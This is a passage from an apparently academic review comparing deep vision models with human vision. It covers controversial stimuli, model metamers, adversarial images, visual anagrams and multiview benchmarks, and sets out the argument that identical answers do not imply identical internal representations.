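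They suggest that the later layers have absorbed human biases from people's descriptions of images. This would explain an error on an unfamiliar figure, since people are known to see lines near the horizontal as closer to horizontal than they are. It would also fit with the fact that most prompts failed to change the answer. Naming the illusion, telling the model to ignore prior knowledge and asking for visual reasoning all left the average between 5.1 and 5.4, compared with 5.45 without them. The researchers also tried 390 introductions. A third described the observer (as a sniper or an octopus, for instance), a third described the observer's surroundings and a third described a neutral situation. These didn't help either, and the averages ranged from 5.5 to 6.4. Only revealing the answer brought the average close to 1.

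A simpler explanation is that the model fails to convert the angle into a dot number and defaults to a number near the middle. Its answer would then also stay the same when the wording changes, and this would explain why it answers "fifth" whichever end the dots are counted from.

The lead of "1" in the middle layers could also reflect either knowledge of where the line goes or a general preference for that digit, since "1" is the correct answer here. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can strongly favour some tokens in earlier layers, whatever the model finally predicts. In the reply about the number five, "5" led from the middle layers on, which is some evidence against a general preference for "1", but that reply names the digit itself. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses.

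Pictures in which the line points to other dots would help decide between these explanations. If the line points to the eighth dot, "8" should be the leading answer in the middle layers. A human-like bias should then move the final answer further down, while a fallback to the middle would move it up. Watanabe and colleagues recommend testing pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column.

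Under either explanation, the error arises after the vision encoder, probably in the language layers. Behavioural tests alone could not have located it this precisely, but the finding comes from one picture and one model. The commercial models might make their errors elsewhere.

### Where the human error arises

Watanabe and colleagues suggest asking the same question about people, which is whether the correct direction is available before they put an answer into words. People make another error in continuing a slanted line in the Poggendorff illusion, where the line touches a vertical one and they misjudge where it would meet a second vertical line further away. Experiments suggest that this error is already present before they put their answer into words.

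Melmoth, Tibber and colleagues (2009), in *The Poggendorff illusion affects manual pointing as well as perceptual judgements*, asked people either to mark the meeting point or point to it rapidly. Adding the vertical line that causes the illusion shifted both responses by about the same amount. Melmoth, Grant and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid eye movements to a virtual target are biased by illusory context*, found a similar shift in people's eye movements, which began about 300 ms after the picture appeared and before people gave a verbal estimate. The 2015 experiment had only five participants, but its results agree with those of the pointing experiment and suggest that the error doesn't start in language.

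The Watanabe figure may work differently, because it has no vertical line touching the slanted one. Without that line, people in the 2009 study marked the meeting point almost correctly, though the slanted line in that study rose at 45°, not 23.5°. The cause of the Poggendorff illusion is also disputed. *The Effects of Adding Pictorial Depth Cues to the Poggendorff Illusion* reports that depth cues weaken it, which supports the explanation that it arises from how people interpret a flat picture as a scene. Other researchers attribute it to how early visual areas process angles. Measuring eye movements with the Watanabe figure would show whether people's error is present before they choose a number.

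## Building images that separate models from people

Agreement between a model and people is weak evidence of internal similarity when rival models would agree with people just as well. Ordinary photographs often fail to separate models, because models that are nearly always right about them must give nearly the same answers. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On more photographs of the same kind, this network could match people's answers better than one that relies on the animals' appearance but makes more mistakes. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter needs images on which their answers differ, such as a phone picture of a wolf.

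### Images on which two models disagree

Golan and colleagues build such images from random noise. For handwritten digits, a program adjusts the pixels until model A detects a 7 and no 3, while model B detects a 3 and no 7. The score for an image is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{p<sub>A</sub>(7), 1 − p<sub>A</sub>(3), p<sub>B</sub>(3), 1 − p<sub>B</sub>(7)}.

Suppose model A gives probabilities of 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while model B gives 0.05 to the 7 and 0.8 to the 3. The score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for the 7 (0.9), one minus A's probability for the 3 (0.9), B's probability for the 3 (0.8), and one minus B's probability for the 7 (0.95). The image therefore scores 0.8, which is above the minimum of 0.75 needed to count as controversial. If B also gave 0.9 to the 7, the score could not exceed 0.1. A person can't agree with both models about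 a controversial image, so each response is evidence against at least one of them.

The first experiment compared nine models trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models, plus 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, even when one network confidently classified an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, so both networks predicted people's ratings of those images poorly. The model that best predicted people's ratings was a generative one that, like Imagen, estimates how probable the image would be under each label.

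The second experiment used seven models, small photographs from ten categories, and 60 people. The best model, JEM-20, had learned both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. It outperformed an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of generative training than the one between Imagen and CLIP. But JEM-20 also refines its input in 20 steps before answering, and the ordinary classifier doesn't. On the controversial images alone, JEM-20's lead over two networks trained to resist tiny misleading changes was not significant, even though those networks had no generative training.

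No model reached the human-human ceiling in either experiment. The models that performed best overall also did worse than ordinary classifiers on ordinary images, whereas a correct model of human recognition should do best on both these and the images built for the test.

These were small models, and the method is hard to scale up. Covering every ordered pair of categories takes 90 images per pair of models when there are ten categories, and 999,000 when there are a thousand. Golan and colleagues suggest sampling the category pairs instead.

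Researchers can also select revealing images instead of synthesising them. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* used images on which people systematically confuse the two materials. On these images, individual people matched the average person's judgements better than even the most predictive network did. Earlier studies had reported networks that matched people as well as people match each other, but they used less diagnostic images.

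### Images that a network treats as the same

Yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are physically different but look identical to people. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

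Suppose that one stage of a network kept only the average brightness of each quarter of the image. A photograph of a cat and a suitable arrangement of four grey squares would then produce the same activity at that stage and at every later one, so the network would call both a cat. People would recognise only the photograph, which would show that the network discards information that people need. The procedure for a real network is:

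1. Record the activity that a photograph produces at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
3. Check that the match is much closer than between two random photographs, and that the network gives both images the same label.
4. Ask people to classify the new image, using the usual sixteen icons.

Feather and colleagues required only that people put the metamer in the same category as the original image, not that they find the two indistinguishable, because people might notice differences that have nothing to do with recognising the object.

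They tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People could recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained on repainted photographs gave similar results. The networks trained on repainted photographs have a much higher shape bias, so texture bias doesn't explain the failure.

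Training a network to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause errors, made its metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Accuracy on the distorted images of Geirhos and colleagues didn't predict recognisability either (a correlation of −0.17), and neither did Brain-Score's measures of similarity to the brain. A model can therefore do well on those benchmarks and still respond to an image that looks like noise to people as it would to a photograph.

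Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. When people couldn't recognise a metamer, the other networks usually couldn't either, which suggests that much of the difference between models and people comes from peculiarities of the individual network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its late-stage metamers for single networks were unrecognisable, but images optimised for several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable.

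People might have peculiarities of this kind too, but nobody can test that in the same way, because the procedure requires full access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the problem in networks, so it isn't inevitable in a system that recognises objects. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that people are free of the problem. Two newer projects search for human metamers in other ways. *MAME* uses people's responses to guide the search, and *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses an image generator to produce scenes from detailed features of the places where a person looked and coarser features of the rest.

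The search method also affects what researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that a network treats as equivalent, but did not use gradients, the usual guide to which pixels to change. For late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than ordinary metamers, even though the new images differed more from the original photographs. Unrecognisable images may therefore be less typical of what a network treats as equivalent than the 2023 results suggest. They are still evidence that the network differs from people, because if a model recognised objects as people do, all of its metamers should be recognisable to people.

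Passing the test would show little by itself, because a "model" that copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer for a photograph would be that same photograph.

### Small changes that sway both people and networks

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people often chose the same labels as networks for many kinds of images made to fool the networks, from television static to natural photographs. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, the agreement fell to near chance.

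Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much subtler changes and a different question. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Brightness values ran from 0 to 255, and no value changed by more than 2 to 16 steps. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

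| Photograph | Change to one version | Change to the other version | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | towards "cat" | away from "cat" | 3–5 points |
| Another object | towards "cat" | the same change, mirrored | 5–7 points |
| Another object | towards "cat" | towards "truck" | 5–7 points |

The last column gives 95% intervals, averaged over several categories and all sizes of change. Each experiment addresses a weakness in another. In the first, people might simply have preferred the sharper cat. The second matches the overall size and statistics of the two changes, but one change might still be more visible. In the third, people saw the same pair with both questions, and their choices depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which neither sharpness nor visibility alone would explain.

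The third experiment is evidence that people and networks share a sensitivity to these changes, but the changes affected people far less. With the smallest changes, people followed the change on 52% of trials, while a network that wasn't used to create the changes followed it on 85.3%. If both chose at random whenever the change didn't sway them, the change decided 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

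Both convolutional networks and transformers produced image changes that swayed people, so the effect can't be explained mainly by a resemblance between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks have learned.

In another experiment, people chose between changes made by the two kinds of network, and picked the transformer's version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges, so they may have been responding to faint traces of a drawn outline. Transformers might represent whole images more as people do, but the result could arise without that similarity.

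### The same parts in a different arrangement

Cue-conflict images show which cue a model favours, but not how well it can use shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured that ability with pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

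An image generator made the pictures by turning noise into an image step by step. At each step, it estimated how to make the current arrangement look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged pieces look more like an elephant, then combined the two estimates. The finished set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

A model scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing earns this on one pair in 81. A model that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give the same answer twice and score zero, and unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise just because a model gets worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

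| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, limited to small patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, an image-text model | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The best models scored close to people, who saw each picture for 750 ms. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but their scores on this test differ by more than 50 points. BagNet scored low, so models are unlikely to be solving the task from small details where two pieces meet.

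Shape bias correlated only moderately with this score (0.64). Training on repainted photographs, adversarial training and limiting how many units are active all raised shape bias, but had little or no effect on how many pairs a model recognised. This supports the earlier suspicion that such methods mostly teach networks to ignore texture.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which image patches could exchange information at a given layer of DINOv2. The score collapsed when each patch in the middle layers could use only patches up to one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant ones. They then compared a network's representations of pictures that shared pieces with its representations of pictures that showed the same animal. In a high-scoring image-text model, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers and the animal in the late ones. In ResNet-50, which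 recognised 16.7% of the pairs, shared pieces mattered most throughout. A high score on this test is thus better evidence that a model uses overall shape than a high shape bias is, though it doesn't show that people combine the parts in the same way.

The low scores are harder to interpret because the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and a network trained only on photographs might fail to recognise animals in this style even without rearranged pieces. If a model's two answers to each pair were independent, a score of 23.6% would correspond to about 49% correct on single pictures. Researchers could separate poor use of arrangement from unfamiliarity with the style by testing the same models on similar paintings that aren't anagrams. With only 72 pairs, a score near 78% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

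### Matching objects across viewpoints

People can also tell that two pictures show the same solid object from different sides. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, built a benchmark called MOCHI to test this. Each trial has three images, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object. The observer has to find the different object or, in some experiments, the matching pair. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are abstract shapes that nobody has seen before. More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of images.

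To score a network, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to its representations of other triplets, so that it learned what distinguishes two views of one object from views of two objects. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy:

| Observer | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 0.44 |
| CLIP, largest version in the results | 0.33 |
| MAE, largest version | −0.06 |

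When an observer has to pick one of three images, a score of 0.78 corresponds to about 85% correct and 0.44 to about 63%. People scored higher even though they had only a few practice trials, while the networks' classifiers learned from many similar triplets. A DINOv2 model with thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest version scored only about 11 points higher.

People and DINOv2 tended to find the same trials difficult (a correlation of 0.35 across trials), but people were often still accurate where the network performed at chance. People also took longer on the trials that the network got wrong. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than 100 ms were about as accurate as the models. People's advantage seems to depend on having time to look, as in the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues with rotated objects. Different people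 looked at much the same parts of the objects, but DINOv2's attention patterns predicted those parts no better than chance. However, these attention patterns may not be a good counterpart to eye movements, since the network receives the whole image at full resolution.

The MOCHI scores date from 2024 and come from each network's final representations, so they may understate what networks can do. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested every layer of ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and the newer DINOv3 on whether two images showed the same thing after rotation. For tasks with text, all the models had the necessary information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it through the final layer. Poor results from the final layer therefore don't show that a network lacks information about three-dimensional shape. Multimodal models may do better still. Gemini 1.5 Flash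 did so with rotated objects, but its task was to name familiar objects, which is different from matching two views of an unfamiliar one.

### Whether benchmarks reward the right thing

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that the field relies too much on prediction. A benchmark such as Brain-Score scores a model on how well it predicts responses to a large, mixed set of images. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property, such as surface texture, and check whether the model's responses change as people's do. Brain-Score includes data from the 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, who varied the images in controlled ways, but it averages over the conditions, so the score doesn't show whether a model handles line drawings as people do.

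A network can score high on representational similarity to a brain without using a similar mechanism. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a patch of pixels to each training photograph, with the patch's position giving away the category. A network learned to classify by the patch. The researchers could raise or lower its representational similarity to a monkey's visual cortex by moving the patches. The similarity was highest when categories that the cortex represents as alike had patches close together, and it then came close to that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. Because the researchers had to arrange the patches deliberately to get this result, it doesn't show how often high scores occur without shared features in practice.

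Another objection is that benchmarks exclude some theories. The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise objects by their parts and how the parts fit together. His theory accounts for many experimental findings, but it can't take a photograph as input, so it gets no score. Bowers and colleagues say that networks, by contrast, explain almost no findings from psychology and are not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best.

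In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, one of the replies in the same issue of the journal, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) accept that current networks fail to explain many psychological findings, but deny that this refutes neural networks in general. A large enough network can implement any computational mechanism, so they regard networks as a language for stating hypotheses, and hold that only a particular network, with its own architecture and training, can be wrong. They add that known failures have led to better models, as when the discovery of texture bias prompted new training methods.

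If this defence holds, neither the failure nor the success of one network counts as evidence about networks in general. The claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision must then be about particular networks, and Bowers and colleagues can reasonably ask which controlled experiments those networks have passed.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues also argue that researchers need not choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. Experiments designed around one theory can miss what matters in natural scenes, while large sets of photographs may fail to distinguish between mechanisms. They point out that researchers can make metamers and controversial stimuli only because networks, unlike verbal theories, respond to any image. This is a strong argument for using networks as research tools, though these tests have mostly exposed differences between networks and people.

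Other replies differ on what should come next. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see networks as a general framework that lets psychologists study human cognition as a whole while still attending to individual findings. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) largely accepts the criticism and reports that the mismatch in strategies between networks and people is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. It proposes better data and learning algorithms as the remedy.

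The blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) connects the dispute to the principle that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Tests using photographs that nearly every accurate model classifies correctly don't meet this standard for claims about mechanism. A controlled experiment can also fall short if its images contain an unintended cue or its response options push people towards one answer, as critics have said of cue-conflict images.

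*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same critics, turns their proposal into a set of tests. It provides images for 30 psychological findings, with adjustable settings and three ways to test a network. Researchers can compare the network's representations of pairs of images, have it classify unusual images, or fit a decoder that estimates a property such as length from its internal activity. Among other things, the tests cover whether a network represents a partly hidden object as complete and whether its length judgements follow Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the length.

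*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave multimodal models 22 tests generated with MindSet, alongside tests that clinicians use with patients, and found widespread deficits. Because these models answer in text, some of the failures may arise after the vision encoder, as the error in the Watanabe illusion seemed to do. Applying MindSet's decoders to the encoder would help show where the failures arise.

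## Why the same answers can come from different internal structure

A model that worked the way human vision does would give the answers people give, but a model that works differently could give them too. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers who use networks as models of the brain often assume that a model which gives people's answers must work the way people do. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. A wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because somebody may have washed a car.

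Guest and Martin collected examples of the reversed inference from published papers, such as one that called networks "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing in the brain because their activity correlated with brain scans. They also point out that researchers selectively apply the rule that a network works like people if it matches them on photographs. Some networks that match people on photographs will call a panda a gibbon after an invisible change to the image, which shows that they don't work like people. These networks disprove the rule, but researchers usually conclude only that the network needs different training or a different design.

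The main illustration is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Nobody could learn how one works by opening the other. Someone who inferred a shared mechanism from the shared behaviour might wrongly conclude that the microchip clock also needs winding.

Some inferences of this kind are sound. We can measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element and infer that of every other sample, because we know that samples of an element are alike in the relevant way. The same inference is much weaker for wax, because "wax" covers many mixtures. To argue from a network to the brain, researchers would need a comparable fact, for instance that anything able to recognise objects this well has to do it in much the same way.

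Few researchers would say that matching answers prove a matching mechanism, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A wet street is still evidence of rain, and good evidence where people rarely wash cars. The strength of the evidence from matching answers likewise depends on how many other mechanisms would produce the same answers, and how likely a trained network is to have one of them.

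### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam argued that physically different systems, such as a human brain and a suitably organised machine, could have the same mental state. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) describes this thesis, known as multiple realizability, as a rare point of wide agreement among analytic philosophers.

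Systems that reach the same answers by different steps challenge the claim that a model and a person perform the same computation. The thesis alone is compatible with that claim, since Marr's child and cash register could use the same algorithm despite being physically different.

A system's internals are still relevant even though different structures can carry out the same function (multiple realizability). McGrath and Russin compare cognitive scientists to someone who has to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. The shape of a piece isn't part of the rules, since chess can be played with coconuts. But in an ordinary set, the pieces in the front row all look the same, which is a good clue that they all move the same way.

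The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave the most extreme example of different steps behind the same answers. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the second party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite.
2. A person types a sentence, and the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it.
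3. The machine picks one of them at random and types its second sentence.
4. The person replies, and the machine searches again for conversations that begin with all three sentences.

Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever the person typed, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its inner processes.

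Block extends the argument to vision. An eye that delivers pictures made of black and white dots can deliver only finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each, though the list would be absurdly long. He estimates that there are about 10<sup>1,500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A single colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10<sup>362,500</sup> forms.

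Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply is fair for his purpose, but it doesn't apply to vision research, because a researcher studying how an actual network classifies images can rule out a table too large to fit in the universe.

The cue-conflict experiment had 1,280 images, so a lookup table with 1,280 lines could reproduce one person's answers perfectly, including every mistake, but it would fail on any new image. A system can therefore agree perfectly with a person on a fixed set of images without any vision at all. This is a good reason to test models on unpublished images.

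Another of Block's examples could be carried out in practice. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. By copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, he plays grandmaster-level chess without knowing any strategy.

### A proof with two layers

A network with two layers and no other operations is enough to prove that identical answers don't require similar representations. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁, which gives the hidden pattern W₁x. The second layer multiplies that pattern by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x.

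Now choose any matrix Q that has an inverse. Replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the old output for every possible x. The hidden pattern, however, has changed from W₁x to QW₁x.

For a concrete case, let both layers start as the identity, so that each passes on its input unchanged, and let

Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

The first layer now turns an input (a, b) into (a + b, b), and the second layer turns (a, b) into (a − b, b), which undoes the change. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for a cat and (0, 1) for a car:

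| | Hidden pattern for the cat | Hidden pattern for the car | Cosine | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Altered network | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The hidden patterns for the cat and the car have a cosine of 0 in the original network and 0.71 in the altered one. Changing the 1 in the top right corner of Q to 10 raises the cosine to 0.995, and changing it to −10 lowers it to −0.995. The similarity of the two hidden patterns therefore cannot be determined from the answers, however many inputs one tests.

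Some choices of Q, such as rotations, leave the representational similarity matrix unchanged because they preserve the lengths of the hidden patterns and the angles between them.

The example counts more against the claim that two networks represent images alike than against the claim that they rely on the same cues. Networks that agree on every input also respond identically when someone removes the cat's fur or distorts its outline, so complete agreement would show that they rely on the same cues, at least in the sense that the same changes to an image change their answers. They may still represent images differently, and a linear probe could hide the difference by undoing Q, as in the example with the lizard, the leaf and the dog.

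### Which solutions fix the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the complete set of weights with which a two-layer linear network fits its training data as well as possible. They divide the set into overlapping regions, according to what the solution keeps as small as possible (measured by the sum of squares):

| Type of solution | What it keeps small | Similarity matrix |
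|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | the overall function W₂W₁ | almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | hidden activity and second-layer weights | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | weights of both layers | fixed by the training data |

To show how much freedom the first two types have, they trained a network to place items in a hierarchy of categories, then chose weights that kept the outputs correct but made the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In the last two types, the hidden patterns can only rotate or reflect, so the similarity matrix can't change. With minimum representation norm, the matrix reflected the hierarchy, and with minimum weight norm, it reflected a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarity of the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have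 different similarity matrices, even when each network's type fixes its matrix.

Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards the fixed types. Neither doing well on new data nor resisting noise in the input does so. In the small example, this is because a new or noisy image passes through both layers, so its effect on the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in the original and the altered network.

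Noise in the weights is different, because the hidden activity multiplies any error in the second layer's weights, and the second layer's weights multiply any error in the first layer's. The output error therefore grows with the sum of squares of the hidden activity plus that of the second-layer weights. For the cat and the car, that sum is 2 + 2 = 4 in the original network and 3 + 3 = 6 in the altered one. A rotation would have left it at 4. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most resistant to weight noise are exactly those with minimum representation norm, so this kind of robustness does determine the similarity matrix.

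This affects the two usual ways of comparing representations. When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions of the free types, the correlation between the networks' similarity matrices varied unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function. How well one network's activity linearly predicted another's depended mainly on their types of solution, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A score may therefore be low for networks that behave identically, or high for networks that behave differently.

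Networks that recognise images aren't linear, and nobody has a complete description of their solutions. But Braun and colleagues showed that internal structure can also vary without changing the answers in a network with 1,024 hidden units that reads handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its label for any training image. Its labels for other images could still differ, so they also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding hidden units that don't affect the answer. These changes could also give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to the task. As in the linear case, networks with added or rescaled units lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

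### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues built their counterexamples deliberately, whereas Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that two different search processes had found. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. The activity of each hidden unit across all positions also forms an image, and these images show how the network builds up the picture.

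One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw fifteen images and picked the most interesting, and the site then made a new generation by randomly changing the networks behind that choice. Nobody set a target, but over many generations users arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among thousands of other pictures.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without altering what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights a little to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels, its skull looked the same as the original.

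The two networks looked very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the images from the hidden units were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output, so the network had apparently learned the two halves of the skull separately.

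Changing one weight at a time made the difference between the networks visible in their pictures. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. With the apple, one weight in the Picbreeder version swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained version tended to alter the stem, body and colour together.

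Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network might be just as orderly but in a rotated form, as with a change of Q. They examined combinations of units instead of single units, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The disorder remained, and it also appeared in networks with a more standard type of unit.

This is better evidence than an elephant constructed for the purpose, because nobody designed either network's internals. It also comes close to showing agreement on every input, since the pixels cover nearly everything these networks are meant to do. But there are only three pictures, and readers have to judge by eye how orderly the internals are. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show in the paper, though they published all the others. They also acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might come to represent symmetry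 once and reuse it. Vision models are trained on millions of photographs, so the skull network may be a poor guide to their internal structure.

The result fits the theory of Braun and colleagues. Every Picbreeder generation randomly changed the weights, so a network whose picture was easily ruined by such changes would have had few appealing descendants, whereas the trained network faced no such selection pressure.

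### Whether training finds such solutions

The same answers could still be evidence of similar internal structure, because training and evolution might reach only a small part of the possible solutions. Braun and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule this out, since it makes no assumption about how a network learns. They also note that gradient descent seems to favour certain solutions even when it isn't explicitly set up to do so.

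Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this small example in *Learning the identity*. They trained two linear layers whose product should be the identity, using correct answers with random noise added. Many pairs of layers compute the identity equally well, including the altered pair above. But training uses a small random sample of data at each step, so the weights keep jittering even after the network has found a solution. The jitter is stronger at some solutions than at others, and the weights slowly drift to where it is weakest.

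For two units with equal noise on both outputs, the strength of the jitter is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the two layers. This sum is again 4 for the original pair and 6 for the altered one, so training should move away from the altered pair and towards rotations and reflections, which leave the similarity matrix unchanged. Arditi and colleagues don't prove that training always ends there, but when they trained networks with sixteen units per layer from sixteen random starts, the resulting layers were very close to rotations or reflections.

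Unequal noise changes the outcome. If the noise has a variance of 1.6 on the first output and 0.4 on the second, the formula of Arditi and colleagues predicts that the first layer will stretch one direction relative to the other, and that the hidden patterns for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) will have a cosine of 0.33. With equal noise the cosine would be 0, although the ideal answer to every input is the same in both cases. Training therefore rules out most of the arbitrary solutions, but the one it favours depends on a detail of the training data that can't be inferred from the finished network's answers.

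*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis (2025)* proves that linear networks of different depths and widths, trained on different views of the same data, can share one representation, apart from rotation and scaling. The theorem applies when all the networks reach the lowest point of a loss that includes the effect of random jitter during training.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is more mixed. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime (2026)* compared orderly solutions with fractured ones like the trained skull network. The orderly solutions were flatter at every network size, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the error less. That should make them easier for training to find, but the share of random starts that led to an orderly solution peaked at one combination of width and depth and declined as networks moved away from it.

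Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then had identical training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' final accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations still differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. In a further five pairs, some difference remained after 50,000 steps of shared training.

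So ordinary training can leave a lasting trace of a network's history. But Mutlu's matched networks gave different answers to about 3% of the images. Because each network was wrong on only about 1.5%, this much disagreement suggests that they mostly made different mistakes. Comparing their error consistency might have distinguished them without examining their internal structure.

Giving the same answers on a whole test set is a much weaker match than giving the same answers on every possible image. Studies with people can only test a finite set of images, so a match can't rule out models that would answer differently on others, such as a lookup table or the network Bowers and colleagues describe, which classifies by a telltale patch of pixels. Better-chosen images can expose such models, as controversial stimuli and metamers have done. But no image would distinguish the original linear network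 from the altered one. Telling them apart requires intervening between the input and the answer, for example by disturbing the weights.

Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to changes in connection strength may explain why brains and networks sometimes have similar representations. Connections between neurons fluctuate in strength, so a brain needs solutions that tolerate these changes, and many training methods keep a network's weights small. They present this as a possible bias of particular systems, not a general law. Both systems would also need to be under the same pressure, because keeping weights small and keeping hidden activity small can lead to different similarity matrices for the same task.

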